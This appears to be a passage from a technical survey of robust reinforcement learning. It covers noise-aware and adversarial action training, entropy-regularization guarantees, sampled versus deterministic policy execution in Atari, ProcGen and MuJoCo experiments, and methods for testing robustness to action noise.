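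One can solve this as an ordinary Markov decision process with altered rewards and transitions:

r_α(s, a) = (1 − α) r(s, a) + α r₀(s)

P_α(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P₀(s′ | s)

where r₀ and P₀ are the average reward and transition probabilities under π₀. The value of a policy in the altered process equals its value in the original one with the noise present. Since the altered process is an ordinary one, it has a deterministic optimal policy.

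Shani and colleagues also prove that reducing the noise never lowers the return of a policy that is optimal for that noise. In every state, such a policy takes the action with the highest value, and an action from π₀ is at best equally good, so replacing some of the noise with the chosen action cannot lower the return. In the cliff grid, the agent that is optimal for a 10 percent rate of random moves does at least as well when those moves stop, although it may still do worse than an agent trained for a grid without noise. The theorem does not cover policies that are not optimal for their noise, such as that of the half-trained robot in the ten-square corridor.

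The guarantee fails for Gaussian noise added to a continuous action, because the noise is centred on the chosen action and the best centre can be a worthless action. Suppose an action earns 1 if it lies within 0.2 of either −1 or 1, and nothing otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. The best mean is 0, from which about 17 percent of draws earn the reward, compared with 15 percent for a mean of 1. If the designer then removes the noise, the agent always plays 0 and earns nothing. With ε-greedy noise, the random action does not depend on the chosen one, so the best choice is also good without the noise.

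This failure is possible but not typical. In six MuJoCo tasks, Shani and colleagues found that policies trained for Gaussian noise scored higher without it.

They also bound what a policy loses under noise, compared with the best noiseless return. If the learner's value estimates are off by δ, the loss is at most

αL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ/(1 − γ).

L is the largest amount an agent can lose by taking one action from π₀ and acting optimally afterwards. More noise raises the first term, but it lowers the second because the agent relies on its faulty estimates less often. In the cliff grid, one random move loses the agent about 28 points on average from an edge square, but less than 1 from the top row. A designer can therefore reduce exploration near the edge and keep it high elsewhere.

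Shani and colleagues tested that idea on a modified cliff grid with a narrow passage between its two halves. With 30 percent random moves everywhere, the optimal policy under that noise stayed in the left half, where a few squares gave small rewards, and never tried for the goal. Cutting the rate to 10 percent in and around the passage improved the results of the exploration-conscious algorithms, but not those of ordinary Q-learning. Training an agent to account for noise can therefore keep it from attempting the task if the assumed noise is too strong.

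One of their algorithms needs only a small change to the training data. It stores the action the agent chose instead of the one it executed, so the learner treats exploration as randomness in the environment. With a fixed exploration rate of 1 percent, this version outscored the standard one in four of five Atari games when tested at a rate of 0.1 percent. It scored about 12,800 against 9,000 in *Riverraid*, but 392 against 402 in *Breakout*.

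### An adversary that replaces or perturbs the action

Random noise is a reasonable model of exploration, but a designer may not know how a motor will fail or which way a robot will be pushed. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) therefore models interference as an adversary that changes the agent's actions to minimize its return. In this action-robust decision process, the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return.

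Two models represent interference as an adversary that acts against the agent. In the probabilistic model, the adversary's action b replaces the agent's action a with probability α, like a sudden push. In the noisy model, the system always executes the blend (1 − α)a + αb, like a steady force on a robot. The noisy model requires continuous actions, while the probabilistic model also works with discrete ones.

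An adversary does more damage than random noise of the same frequency. If it controls 10 percent of moves in the cliff grid, it can use every one of them to push the agent down, which raises the chance of falling along the edge from 22 to 65 percent. The middle row is no longer safe either, because two pushes in succession are now common enough that the expected penalty for falling exceeds the penalty for the far route's two extra moves.

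In the probabilistic model, the agent never needs to randomize. Let q(s, a) be the immediate reward for a plus the discounted value of the next state, assuming that the contest continues with best play on both sides. The value of a state is then

v(s) = (1 − α) max q(s, a) + α min q(s, b),

with the maximum over the agent's actions and the minimum over the adversary's. The agent's choice affects only the first term, so one fixed action per state is enough, as in an ordinary decision process.

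The noisy model has no such separation, because the two actions combine before the environment responds. In a single-state example, actions range from −1 to 1, and the reward is the absolute value of the executed action. (Tessler and colleagues use its square, with the same conclusion.) For α up to 0.5, if the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, and the executed action is (1 − α) − α, or 1 − 2α. No other fixed action guarantees the agent a higher reward.

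If the agent instead flips a fair coin between −1 and 1, the adversary's action subtracts from one outcome exactly what it adds to the other. The average reward is

½[(1 − α) + αb] + ½[(1 − α) − αb] = 1 − α.

No policy can guarantee more, since an adversary that plays 0 limits every reward to 1 − α.

| α | Noisy model, fixed action | Noisy model, fair coin | Probabilistic model, fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|
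| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin-flip policy loses this advantage when executed deterministically. Always taking one of its two equally probable actions guarantees only 1 − 2α, and taking their mean, 0, guarantees nothing.

Randomizing helps only because the adversary, by definition, knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of the coin flip. If it could see the drawn action, it would always push the opposite way, and randomizing would also guarantee only 1 − 2α. Tessler and colleagues suggest that extra weight on a robot acts like an opposing force, but such a force reacts to what the robot actually does, so randomizing should not help against it. The argument for a stochastic policy is stronger for disturbances that do not react to the action, such as wind.

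### Algorithms for the probabilistic model

When the rewards and transition probabilities are known, Tessler and colleagues find the optimal policy by policy iteration, which repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and find the agent's best reply. This is an ordinary decision process.
2. Calculate the value of each state under the two policies, and have the adversary switch to the action with the lowest value in each state.

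In a softer variant, the adversary moves only a fraction η of its probability to the new action. Each round multiplies the largest error in the state values by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99 and a full switch (η = 1), this bound is 0.99, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most about 460 rounds. With η = 0.1, it takes up to about 4,600. Tessler and colleagues expect the slower variant to be less sensitive to errors in the estimated values, but they do not prove it.

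The second step is easy because the adversary can ignore the agent's current action. In the noisy model, it has to solve a small game in every state, and both sides may need to randomize. The neural-network version of the method avoids this by training a deterministic agent against a deterministic adversary in both models. Its search in the noisy model therefore excludes stochastic policies, which may be optimal. It still produced policies more robust than DDPG's in most of the MuJoCo tasks Tessler and colleagues tried, but the convergence proof does not cover it.

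Policy iteration also requires a known environment. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement for problems with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length. Its algorithm, Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC), trains in a simulator without interference and adds interference itself by playing an adversarial action with probability α.

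ARRLC keeps a high and a low estimate of each action's value. The agent takes the action with the highest high estimate, and the simulated adversary takes the one with the lowest low estimate. Both estimates include a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as the algorithm gathers data. With high probability, the following order holds throughout training:

high estimate ≥ best achievable value ≥ current policy's value ≥ low estimate,

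where both values assume the worst adversary. The low estimate is thus a certificate of what the current policy will earn under interference, and the gap between the estimates limits how far that policy is from the best one. A certificate of this kind concerns average return. It doesn't limit the probability of a fall unless the reward is defined so that the return measures falls.

For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, ARRLC finds a policy within Δ of the best robust return after a number of episodes on the order of

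SAH³/Δ²,

ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that Δ is small. Its regret, the total shortfall from the best robust return over K episodes, grows as √(SAH³K), so four times as many episodes only double it. Both rates match the known lower limits for learning without an adversary, up to logarithmic factors. Robustness to replaced actions therefore makes learning no harder in the worst case, as far as these rates go. General algorithms for two-player games need more episodes by a factor of A or H². Some of the saving plausibly comes from the separation in the value equation, which spares the learner from considering every pair of actions.

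The rates still imply very large numbers of episodes. The cliff grid has 38 safe squares and four actions. With 50-step episodes and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, one move is worth about 0.01. For the hardest problem of this size, the limit for learning to that precision is nearly 200 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, though a simple grid should need far fewer.

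### Entropy regularization as protection against an adversary

Action-robust training needs a second policy for the adversary. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) examines how much protection ordinary entropy regularization provides without one. In the opening example, a simulated robot pushes a puck to a goal, and a barrier appears only at test time. The entropy-regularized policy had learned many routes and often got around the barrier, while a deterministic policy from standard training almost always hit it. The two policies differ in both training and form of execution, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of each.

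Their first theorem concerns changes to the reward. A single decision shows how it works. An adversary subtracts an amount d(a) from the reward of each action, and its budget B limits the total:

ln Σ exp(d(a)) ≤ B.

On average, the adversary can take at most B − H(π) from a policy, where H(π) is the policy's entropy. With B = 1.5, it can take almost 1.5 from a policy that nearly always chooses the same action, by concentrating its budget on that action, but only 1.5 − ln 2, or about 0.8, from a policy that chooses evenly between two actions. The guaranteed reward is the expected reward plus H(π) − B. Since B is constant, the policy that maximizes the guaranteed reward is the entropy-regularized optimum at a temperature of 1.

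The main theorem extends this to changes in the transition probabilities, by converting them into equivalent changes in reward. It requires positive rewards, and it applies to a policy trained on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) ln r + entropy of the next state,

where r is the reward that matters and T is the number of steps. Let J be the entropy-regularized return for r̄ in the original environment. For every altered environment within the adversary's budget B, the return in terms of r is then at least

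T exp(J − B).

Eysenbach and Levine state the bound without subtracting B, but a one-step case shows that the term is necessary. Suppose two actions both earn 1 and lead to a fixed outcome, and the policy chooses each with equal probability. J is then ln 2, and the bound without B gives a guaranteed return of 2, although the agent can only earn 1. Their formula also gives a budget of ln 2, and subtracting it from J lowers the guarantee to 1. For a fixed budget, the correction does not change which policy has the best guarantee.

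The budget limits the average of a divergence that adds up, over the steps of an episode,

ln Σ p(s′ | s, a)/p̃(s′ | s, a),

where p is the original transition probability, p̃ is the altered one, and the sum covers all actions and next states. The divergence is large when a transition that was common in training becomes rare. The adversary can spend its budget on big changes in a few states or small ones in many.

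Occasional replacement of the agent's action fits this description. If interference replaces 10 percent of actions, every original transition keeps at least 90 percent of its probability, so the interference adds at most 0.11 per step to the divergence. A perfectly solid barrier does not fit because it makes some transitions impossible, which makes the divergence infinite. The theorem also requires the next state to have finite entropy, which rules out noiseless simulators with continuous states, such as the standard MuJoCo hopper.

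Even where the theorem applies, the guarantee can be very weak. In a deterministic grid with four actions, the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39, per step before the adversary changes anything. An ε-greedy policy with 10 percent random moves has an entropy of only 0.35. Over 17 steps, this difference reduces the guaranteed return by a factor of more than 40 million. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a relatively large weight on entropy.

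The pessimistic reward raises a similar problem. For a hopper, it shrinks the difference between standing still (about 1 point per step) and hopping (about 3) to ln 3/1,000, or about 0.0011 per step. At a temperature of 1, entropy would dominate training, and the policy would probably be close to random. SAC is usually trained on the hopper with the ordinary reward and a lower temperature, which is a different problem from the one in the theorem.

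The guarantee covers only sampled execution, because J averages over actions drawn from the policy and includes the policy's entropy at every step. With a finite set of actions, always taking the most probable one reduces that entropy to zero, which removes the part of the bound that came from acting unpredictably. The most probable action may still perform well under disturbances, for instance if training has led the agent to states with many acceptable actions, but showing this would require a separate argument.

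## Experiments that run the same trained policy with and without sampling

Counterexamples prove that sampling can matter, but they don't show how often it does in trained networks. To measure that, researchers can save a trained network, run it with and without sampling, and compare the returns. Because both runs use the same trained network, any difference beyond chance comes from how the agent picks its actions.

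### Continuous control

Haarnoja and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2018 on Ant, a simulated four-legged MuJoCo robot. They plotted the returns of SAC's training episodes, which used sampled actions, beside those of evaluation episodes, which used the mean action. Returns were generally higher with the mean action. The comparison covers only one task, and the two curves don't describe exactly the same policy because the network kept changing during the training episodes.

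Ball and Roberts (2021), in *OffCon³*, derive an approximation that helps explain the result. For one action dimension and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

sampled return − deterministic return ≈ (σ²/2) × average of ∂²Q/∂a²,

where Q is the action value and the second derivative is taken at the mean action. The first derivative drops out because the noise is equally likely to push the action up or down. If the mean is the best action, the value curves downward on both sides, so sampling loses return. With a second derivative of −20, the loss is 0.9 points at σ = 0.3 but only 0.1 at σ = 0.1. If the mean lies in a dip between two good actions, the sign flips and sampling helps.

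The formula compares the two rules on the same states, so it doesn't account for the different states each rule later visits. It also fails if the noise is large enough to reach actions where the value drops suddenly, as it does near a fall.

Ball and Roberts also trained a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus on HalfCheetah, a two-legged MuJoCo runner. The spread of its action distribution soon shrank almost to zero, so sampling an action would differ little from taking the mean. The gap on Ant is therefore probably a by-product of SAC's entropy bonus.

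Flow policies, a newer type, turn random starting noise into an action through a series of small steps, which lets them represent action distributions with several separate peaks. Setting the starting noise to zero makes the action deterministic. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (Yi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies for robot arms both with random starting noise and with zero noise. In one action dimension, zero noise gives the median action, because the steps preserve the order of the starting values. If the policy has two equal peaks, the median lies between them, so using zero noise could steer a car into a post that the actions at both peaks would avoid.

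### A comparison between separately trained policies

Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy (2025), in *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control*, also ran a stochastic policy deterministically, but they compared it with a different network. They trained SAC and TD3, a refinement of DDPG, for four million steps each to hover a simulated quadcopter one metre above the ground by setting its four rotor speeds. SAC adjusted its temperature automatically during training. Both agents then flew without sampling.

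When training flights began within half a metre of the target along each axis, the TD3 and SAC agents both recovered from a far corner of that region. TD3 crashed when it started 0.8 metres away along each horizontal axis, while SAC recovered from 1.5 metres. When the training region extended 2.5 metres, TD3 crashed from a far corner, while SAC recovered even from a point outside the region.

SAC also had a higher return in the smaller region, about 2.75 million against TD3's 175,000. But the reward includes the term 1/(7d), where d is the distance to the target, so the reward grows without limit as the quadcopter gets closer. Over a full episode of 502 steps, a constant error of about 0.4 millimetres would give TD3's return, and one of about 0.03 millimetres would give SAC's. The recoveries are better evidence of a practical difference, although Mahran and colleagues show only single flights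 and one learning curve per agent.

The study suggests that entropy-regularized training can produce a better deterministic controller. It doesn't measure the effect of turning sampling off, which would require flying the same SAC network with and without sampling. SAC's advantage over TD3 may not carry over to other tasks. With matched settings and five training seeds, Ball and Roberts found that SAC did better on HalfCheetah and TD3 did better on Hopper.

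### Forty agents in eight Atari games

Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, trained five PPO agents on each of eight Atari games, for 10 million steps per agent. They ran every agent for 100 episodes under each of eleven rules:

- The deterministic rule takes the action with the highest network score.
- Five softmax rules divide the scores by T before turning them into probabilities, with T set to 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 10. Ordinary sampling is T = 1. Lower values sharpen the distribution, and T = 10 makes it almost uniform.
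- The linear rule subtracts the lowest score from all of them and makes each probability proportional to the result, which usually gives a much flatter distribution.
- Four pruning rules remove the one or two lowest-scoring actions, then apply either softmax at T = 1 or the linear rule.

T is a test-time setting, separate from the temperature α used in training. The table gives mean scores, except in the last column, which gives the entropy under ordinary sampling as a share of the maximum for that game.

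| Game | Deterministic | Ordinary sampling | Best rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 1,056 | 1,106 (T = 0.5) | 55% |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 96.6 | 98.2 (deterministic) | 20% |
| Breakout | 154 | 205 | 242 (T = 0.5) | 52% |
| Enduro | 775 | 678 | 787 (T = 0.1) | 56% |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.1 (softmax, one action removed) | 3% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 13,740 | 31,318 (T = 0.1) | 58% |
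| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 (deterministic) | 63% |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 2,405 | 3,894 (deterministic) | 49% |

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary sampling, which is the policy PPO trained, beat the deterministic rule in three games and lost in five. They emphasize that some randomness beat the deterministic rule in five games, by 57 percent in Breakout. That comparison favors randomness because it pits the one deterministic rule against the best of ten alternatives, chosen on the same episodes that supply the scores.

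Some of the five wins are also weak. In Enduro, the 12-point difference is about one standard error, even if all 500 episodes per rule count as independent. Freeway has three actions and the pruned softmax rule removes two, so it should be identical to the deterministic rule. Its reported entropy is zero, as expected, but it scored 22.0 while the deterministic rule scored 21.4. The code may have differed from the description, so Freeway's small gain is poor evidence for sampling.

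Breakout provides a check on measurement error because two of the rules are equivalent there. The linear rule always gives the lowest-ranked remaining action a probability of zero, so once two of Breakout's four actions have been removed, it always picks the top one, as the deterministic rule does. It scored 146, and the deterministic rule scored 154. The gain of 88 points at T = 0.5 is much larger than this 8-point difference.

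#### Variability

Jang and colleagues measure stability by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. They report that it rose from 0.00 to 2.90 in Pong as randomness increased. The 2.90 comes from the linear rule with two actions removed. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points and a mean of only 2.8, on a scale from −21 to 21, and dividing by a mean near zero inflates the ratio. The almost uniform rule lost nearly every point, so its standard deviation was only about 1.5.

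Ordinary sampling made scores in Qbert much less consistent, raising the coefficient from 0.18 to 0.68. In Kung-Fu Master it had the opposite effect, reducing the coefficient from 0.54 to 0.24 and raising the worst score from 3,400 to 5,800, although the mean fell by 40 percent. An operator's choice of rule might therefore depend on whether they care more about the worst episode or the average.

#### Removing unlikely actions

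Pruning changed little when the policy already gave the removed actions almost no probability. In Alien, ordinary sampling scored 1,056, removing one action gave 1,034, and removing two gave 1,008. Pruning helped the flat linear rule much more. In Qbert, removing two of the six actions raised its score from 372 to 1,201, still less than a third of the deterministic score. The lower score under sampling therefore came partly from bad actions and partly from spreading probability too evenly over the rest.

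#### The value-function explanation

Jang and colleagues attribute the losses from sampling to errors in the value function, which predicts the return from each state. Their evidence is the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which compares the prediction before an action with the reward and the prediction after it. In Kung-Fu Master at T = 2, the average error after the least likely actions was −10.7. They interpret such negative errors as a sign that the value function is too optimistic about situations it rarely met in training.

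A perfectly accurate value function would also produce negative errors here. If a policy takes an action worth 10 with probability 0.9 and an action worth 0 with probability 0.1, the state's value is 9. The error then averages +1 after the good action and −9 after the bad one. The negative error means only that the unlikely action was worse than average. PPO doesn't use its value function to choose actions at test time, so value errors cannot directly cause the losses.

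### Procedurally generated games

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares sampled and deterministic execution on eight games from ProcGen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. For each game, Keshari trained six PPO networks, using three seeds for each of two image-processing designs. The networks trained on 200 levels per game and were tested on 100 others. Each network played 384 test episodes sampling its actions and 384 always taking the most probable action, on the same draws of levels. An agent that chose actions uniformly at random also played those levels.

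| Game | Random play | Sampled | Most probable action | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 66% |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 77% |
| bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 73% |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 83% |
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 77% |
| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 90% |
| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 86% |
| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 95% |

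In miner, sampling scored about five times as much as random play, while always taking the most probable action scored less than random play in all six networks. Sampling also did better in coinrun and heist. Taking the most probable action did better in all six fruitbot networks and in five of the six bossfight networks. The differences in the other three games were small enough to be chance variation.

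These agents trained for only 8 million steps and were mostly weak players, so the results may exaggerate the gap for fully trained agents. In heist, however, the gap remained after 25 million steps with more environments running in parallel. Sampling scored 3.00 on new levels, while taking the most probable action scored 0.92.

Keshari tested whether the collapse happens because the policy splits probability among equivalent actions. Several of ProcGen's 15 actions have the same effect, and in miner, three of them move left. If each of those has a probability of 0.15 and "up" has 0.2, the most probable action is "up", even though the policy moves left 45 percent of the time when sampled. He therefore added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. This changed the kind of action chosen on 38 percent of miner's steps, but the score was still only 0.47. Split probabilities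 do not seem to explain the collapse, although his grouping could miss actions that are equivalent only in some states.

### Hidden state, soft values and leftover entropy

Soft values are unlikely to explain the Atari and ProcGen results. Both studies used PPO with a small entropy bonus, but standard PPO applies that bonus only to the current state's action distribution. The bonus is not included in the value of future states, so it does not reward reaching states with many options. SAC's values do include that reward, but a simpler explanation for the Ant result is that adding noise to a good action makes it worse.

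Leftover entropy is a good explanation for the results in miner, heist and coinrun. Their policies were still broad when training ended, and always taking an action that is only slightly more probable than the others can make an agent repeat the same failure, like the half-trained robot that never left its first square. Uncertainty about new levels cannot be the whole cause, because in miner, always taking the most probable action also did badly on the training levels, scoring 1.21 against 7.48 for sampling.

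A policy's entropy does not predict whether sampling or taking the most probable action scores higher. Miner and fruitbot had almost the same entropy, both before and after Keshari merged equivalent actions, yet switching to the most probable action cut miner's score by 90 percent and raised fruitbot's by 13 percent. One plausible reason is that fruitbot scrolls forward whatever the player does, so the agent cannot get stuck, whereas a miner that keeps walking into a wall stays there. Pong's high entropy and tiny score gap between the two rules may also reflect actions with equivalent effects.

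Hidden state may explain the advantage of sampling in Breakout. Jang and colleagues suggest that sampling breaks repetitive loops or helps when different situations look the same to the agent. Their agents saw only the last four frames, which show the ball's motion but not everything that happened earlier. Repeating the comparison with an agent that has memory would test this explanation, since the advantage of sampling should shrink if hidden state is the cause.

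The agent's score in Kung-Fu Master rose from 22,803 to 31,318 with a little randomness, then fell to 19,290 at T = 0.5. A little randomness may help the agent escape loops, and more may cause mistakes, but no experiment has separated the two effects. It is also unclear why the Bossfight policies, which had high entropy, did better without sampling.

### Defaults that change the score

Software defaults often determine whether a policy's actions are sampled, without the researcher noticing. In Stable-Baselines3, the function that returns an action samples from a stochastic policy by default, while the library's standard evaluation function uses the deterministic action. A researcher's own test loop can therefore give a different score from the evaluation function, even with the same saved network.

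In klausk55's thread, arturn defended RLlib's default of sampling from policy-gradient policies, arguing that sampling works whether the best policy is random or deterministic. That holds if training has narrowed the policy's action distribution wherever randomness is harmful. Another participant pointed out that entropy regularization changes this.

Keshari examined the published code of twelve ProcGen projects. Eleven tested their agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled when evaluating policy-gradient agents. Nine of those did not explicitly choose between sampled and deterministic actions in the code that ran the evaluation. Robotics papers often use deterministic actions instead. For example, *SegDAC* (2025), a paper on visual generalization, reports using the mean action for all stochastic policies.

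If two papers don't state their rule for choosing actions, a difference between their scores may come from the rule rather than from their algorithms. The same Qbert agents score 62 percent more with the deterministic rule than with ordinary sampling, and a reader could mistake that gain for the effect of a better training method. The rule can also reverse a ranking. In miner, Keshari's multiscale network design beat the standard one by 6.26 to 5.60 with sampling but lost by 0.50 to 0.70 with the most probable action, though neither difference is reliable with only three seeds per design.

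### Designing a paired test

A good test starts both versions of the policy from the same initial states, because some starts are easier than others. If X and Y are the two scores from one start, the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 100 points. With unrelated starts, it takes 800 episodes per rule to bring the standard error of the difference down to 5 points. If common starts give the scores a correlation of 0.8, 160 episodes per rule are enough. Common starts help less in tasks where a slight change of action soon leads to a completely different episode.

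In a noiseless simulator, a deterministic policy produces the same episode every time it runs from a given starting state, so the tester needs many different starting states. The sampled version also needs several episodes from each one, run with different random seeds.

More episodes cannot replace more training runs. If the effect of sampling varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average effect over five runs cannot fall below about 9 points, however many episodes each agent plays. The choice of levels can also affect the result. When Keshari compared his two network designs on heist, the p-value for the difference in test scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three draws of levels. He therefore fixed the draws in advance and averaged over them.

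The report should state exactly which deterministic action was used, the entropy weight used in training, and the entropy of the final policy, measured over whole episodes. For one starpilot network group, Keshari measured an entropy of 2.15 on the first 1,024 states of the evaluation but 1.58 on a sample from all the states visited. To find out whether entropy itself causes the gap, researchers would need to train agents with several entropy weights on the same game, because different games also differ in other ways that could affect the gap.

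## Measuring robustness to action noise in MuJoCo tasks

A paired test can also measure the effect of execution noise. The experimenter keeps the trained network fixed and alters each action after the policy has chosen it. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the network so that it stops learning.
2. Choose sampled or deterministic execution and use it at every noise level.
3. Choose a type of noise and a series of levels, starting from zero.
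4. On each step, take the policy's action a, draw the noise n, and send clip(a + n, −L, L) to the simulator. L is the torque limit, and the clip function moves anything outside the range to the nearest limit.
5. Run many episodes at each level, with several independently trained networks.
6. Plot the result against the noise level and show how much it varies between networks.

The policy never observes n, only the state that follows, so it can correct an error on the next step but cannot anticipate it.

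If step 2 uses sampled execution, the plot's point at zero added noise still includes the policy's own randomness, which can mask the effect of a little added noise. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) turned off SAC's sampling in *Beyond Expected Return* to compare SAC fairly with other algorithms under noise.

In step 5, the tester can draw one set of standard Gaussian numbers z and reuse it at every noise level, with n = σz. Differences between levels then depend less on chance, at least until the episodes diverge.

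### Types of noise

Independent Gaussian noise is the most common choice, and it suits a motor whose error is the sum of many small causes. The noise is occasionally large. A full Hopper episode has 3,000 draws (three hinges for 1,000 steps), and about eight will be more than three standard deviations from zero.

Uniform noise between −b and b has a standard deviation of b/√3, so b must be about 0.35 to match Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The uniform noise then never exceeds 0.35 in magnitude, but the Gaussian noise occasionally does. If a policy does worse under the Gaussian noise, these rare large errors are a likely cause. A uniform range that isn't centred on zero also adds a constant push to the actions, so the test no longer measures only robustness to random noise.

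Independent errors partly cancel over several steps, but the errors of a worn gearbox or a miscalibrated motor may persist. A simple model of time-correlated noise is

nₜ = ρnₜ₋₁ + σ√(1 − ρ²) zₜ,

where ρ is the share of the previous error that carries over. The standard deviation on any single step is σ whatever the value of ρ. But over 25 Hopper steps, or a fifth of a second, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.04 if σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0, and 0.14 if ρ = 0.9. A test with independent noise can therefore make a policy look much more tolerant than it would be on a motor with slow drift.

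Replacement noise discards the policy's action with probability p and executes a random one instead. The replacement always lies within the action limits, so it needs no clipping. The effect of the noise depends on the action being replaced. With p = 0.1 and replacements drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the executed torque has a standard deviation of 0.18 if the policy always outputs 0, but 0.35 if it always outputs 1. So no single Gaussian noise level matches a given replacement rate for every policy.

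### Noise during training or only at test

A robustness test measures something different if the noise is also present in training. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an "in-training" protocol, where the disturbance acts during both training and testing, from a "post-training" protocol, where it acts only during testing.

A post-training test measures how well a finished policy tolerates action noise that was absent during training, while an in-training test measures how well an algorithm learns with the noise present. A poor in-training score may mean that no policy can do well under that much noise, or that the noise slowed learning and the agent needed more training. Training each agent with noise and then testing it both with and without noise helps to separate these explanations.

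Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024) used a mixed protocol in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*. They trained agents with a small amount of Gaussian action noise, then multiplied its standard deviation at test time. Their horizontal axis shows the multiplier, where 1 is the noise level used in training. This measures how well agents tolerate more noise than they were trained with, which is probably closer to the situation of an engineer who has only a rough measurement of a motor's error.

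### Torque limits and clipping

The same noise can be mild on one robot and severe on another because their torque limits differ. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists limits of −1 and 1 for the hopper and, on its *Humanoid* page, −0.4 and 0.4 for a simulated human figure.

| Task | Torques | Limits | Noise of 0.1 as a share of the limit | Episode ends in a fall | Reward per step for staying up |
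|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | −1 to 1 | 10% | Yes | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | −1 to 1 | 10% | No | None |
| Walker2d | 6 | −1 to 1 | 10% | Yes | 1 |
| Humanoid | 17 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 25% | Yes | 5 |

A comparison across tasks should therefore state the noise as a fraction of the action limit. Equal fractions still don't make the tasks equally hard, because the humanoid receives 17 independent errors per step and the hopper receives three.

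Noise also slightly increases the penalty for large torques. On the humanoid, noise of 0.1 adds about 0.1 × 17 × 0.1² = 0.017 points of penalty per step, compared with a reward of 5 for staying up. Nearly all of the loss in return therefore comes from the noise's effect on the robot's motion.

Clipping complicates matters further because it treats policies differently depending on how hard they push. Suppose a policy asks for the maximum torque of 1, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. Half of the draws are positive, and clipping returns all of those to 1. The negative draws get through. The average executed torque is then

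1 − 0.2/√(2π) ≈ 0.92.

The table gives the same calculation for other torques.

| Torque the policy chose | Draws clipped | Average executed torque | Standard deviation after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 31% | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.12 |

When a policy switches between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, clipping thus weakens the torque in each direction on average and leaves the noise with only about 60 percent of the intended spread. A policy that uses moderate torques gets the full spread with no loss of torque. If the first policy keeps more of its return, this may be because clipping removed much of the noise. The tester can check this by recording the executed actions and reporting the actual bias and spread of the noise.

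A real motor also has a maximum torque, so clipping is realistic and needn't be removed. But that limit doesn't bound errors that arise after the motor, such as in a gearbox.

### Summary measures

Each noise level produces a distribution of returns, and different summaries of that distribution can favor different policies. Suppose two hopper policies each run for 100 episodes at one noise level. Policy A earns 3,000 points in 90 episodes, but falls early in the other 10 and earns 500 in each. Policy B earns 2,700 in every episode. Without noise, A earned 3,500 and B earned 2,800.

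| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 2,750 | 2,700 |
| Share of noise-free return kept | 79% | 96% |
| Mean of the worst tenth of episodes | 500 | 2,700 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 0% |
| Mean of the middle half of episodes | 3,000 | 2,700 |

A has the higher mean return, but B is better on the three measures that matter most for a robot that must not fall. The percentage of noise-free return that a policy keeps under noise adjusts for differences in noise-free scores, but it can also give mediocre policies a high score. A hopper that stands still earns about 1,000 points with or without mild noise, so it keeps 100 percent of its return.

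The noise level at which performance collapses has a similar weakness. Testers might define it as the lowest level at which mean return drops below half its noise-free value. If A and B both averaged 1,600 points at some higher level, A would count as collapsed, because its threshold is 1,750 (half of 3,500), but B would not, because its threshold is 1,400 (half of 2,800). An absolute threshold, such as a failure rate of 50 percent, avoids this. The spacing of the tested noise levels also limits how precisely testers can locate the collapse.

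The mean of the worst tenth is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10 percent level. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, classes CVaR as a risk-sensitive objective, which depends on how likely each outcome is. A robust objective instead depends only on the worst plausible environment. Rigter objects that the robust approach may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve one that is very unlikely. The robust approach also usually evaluates a policy by its expected return in that worst environment, which leaves out the risk in any single run.

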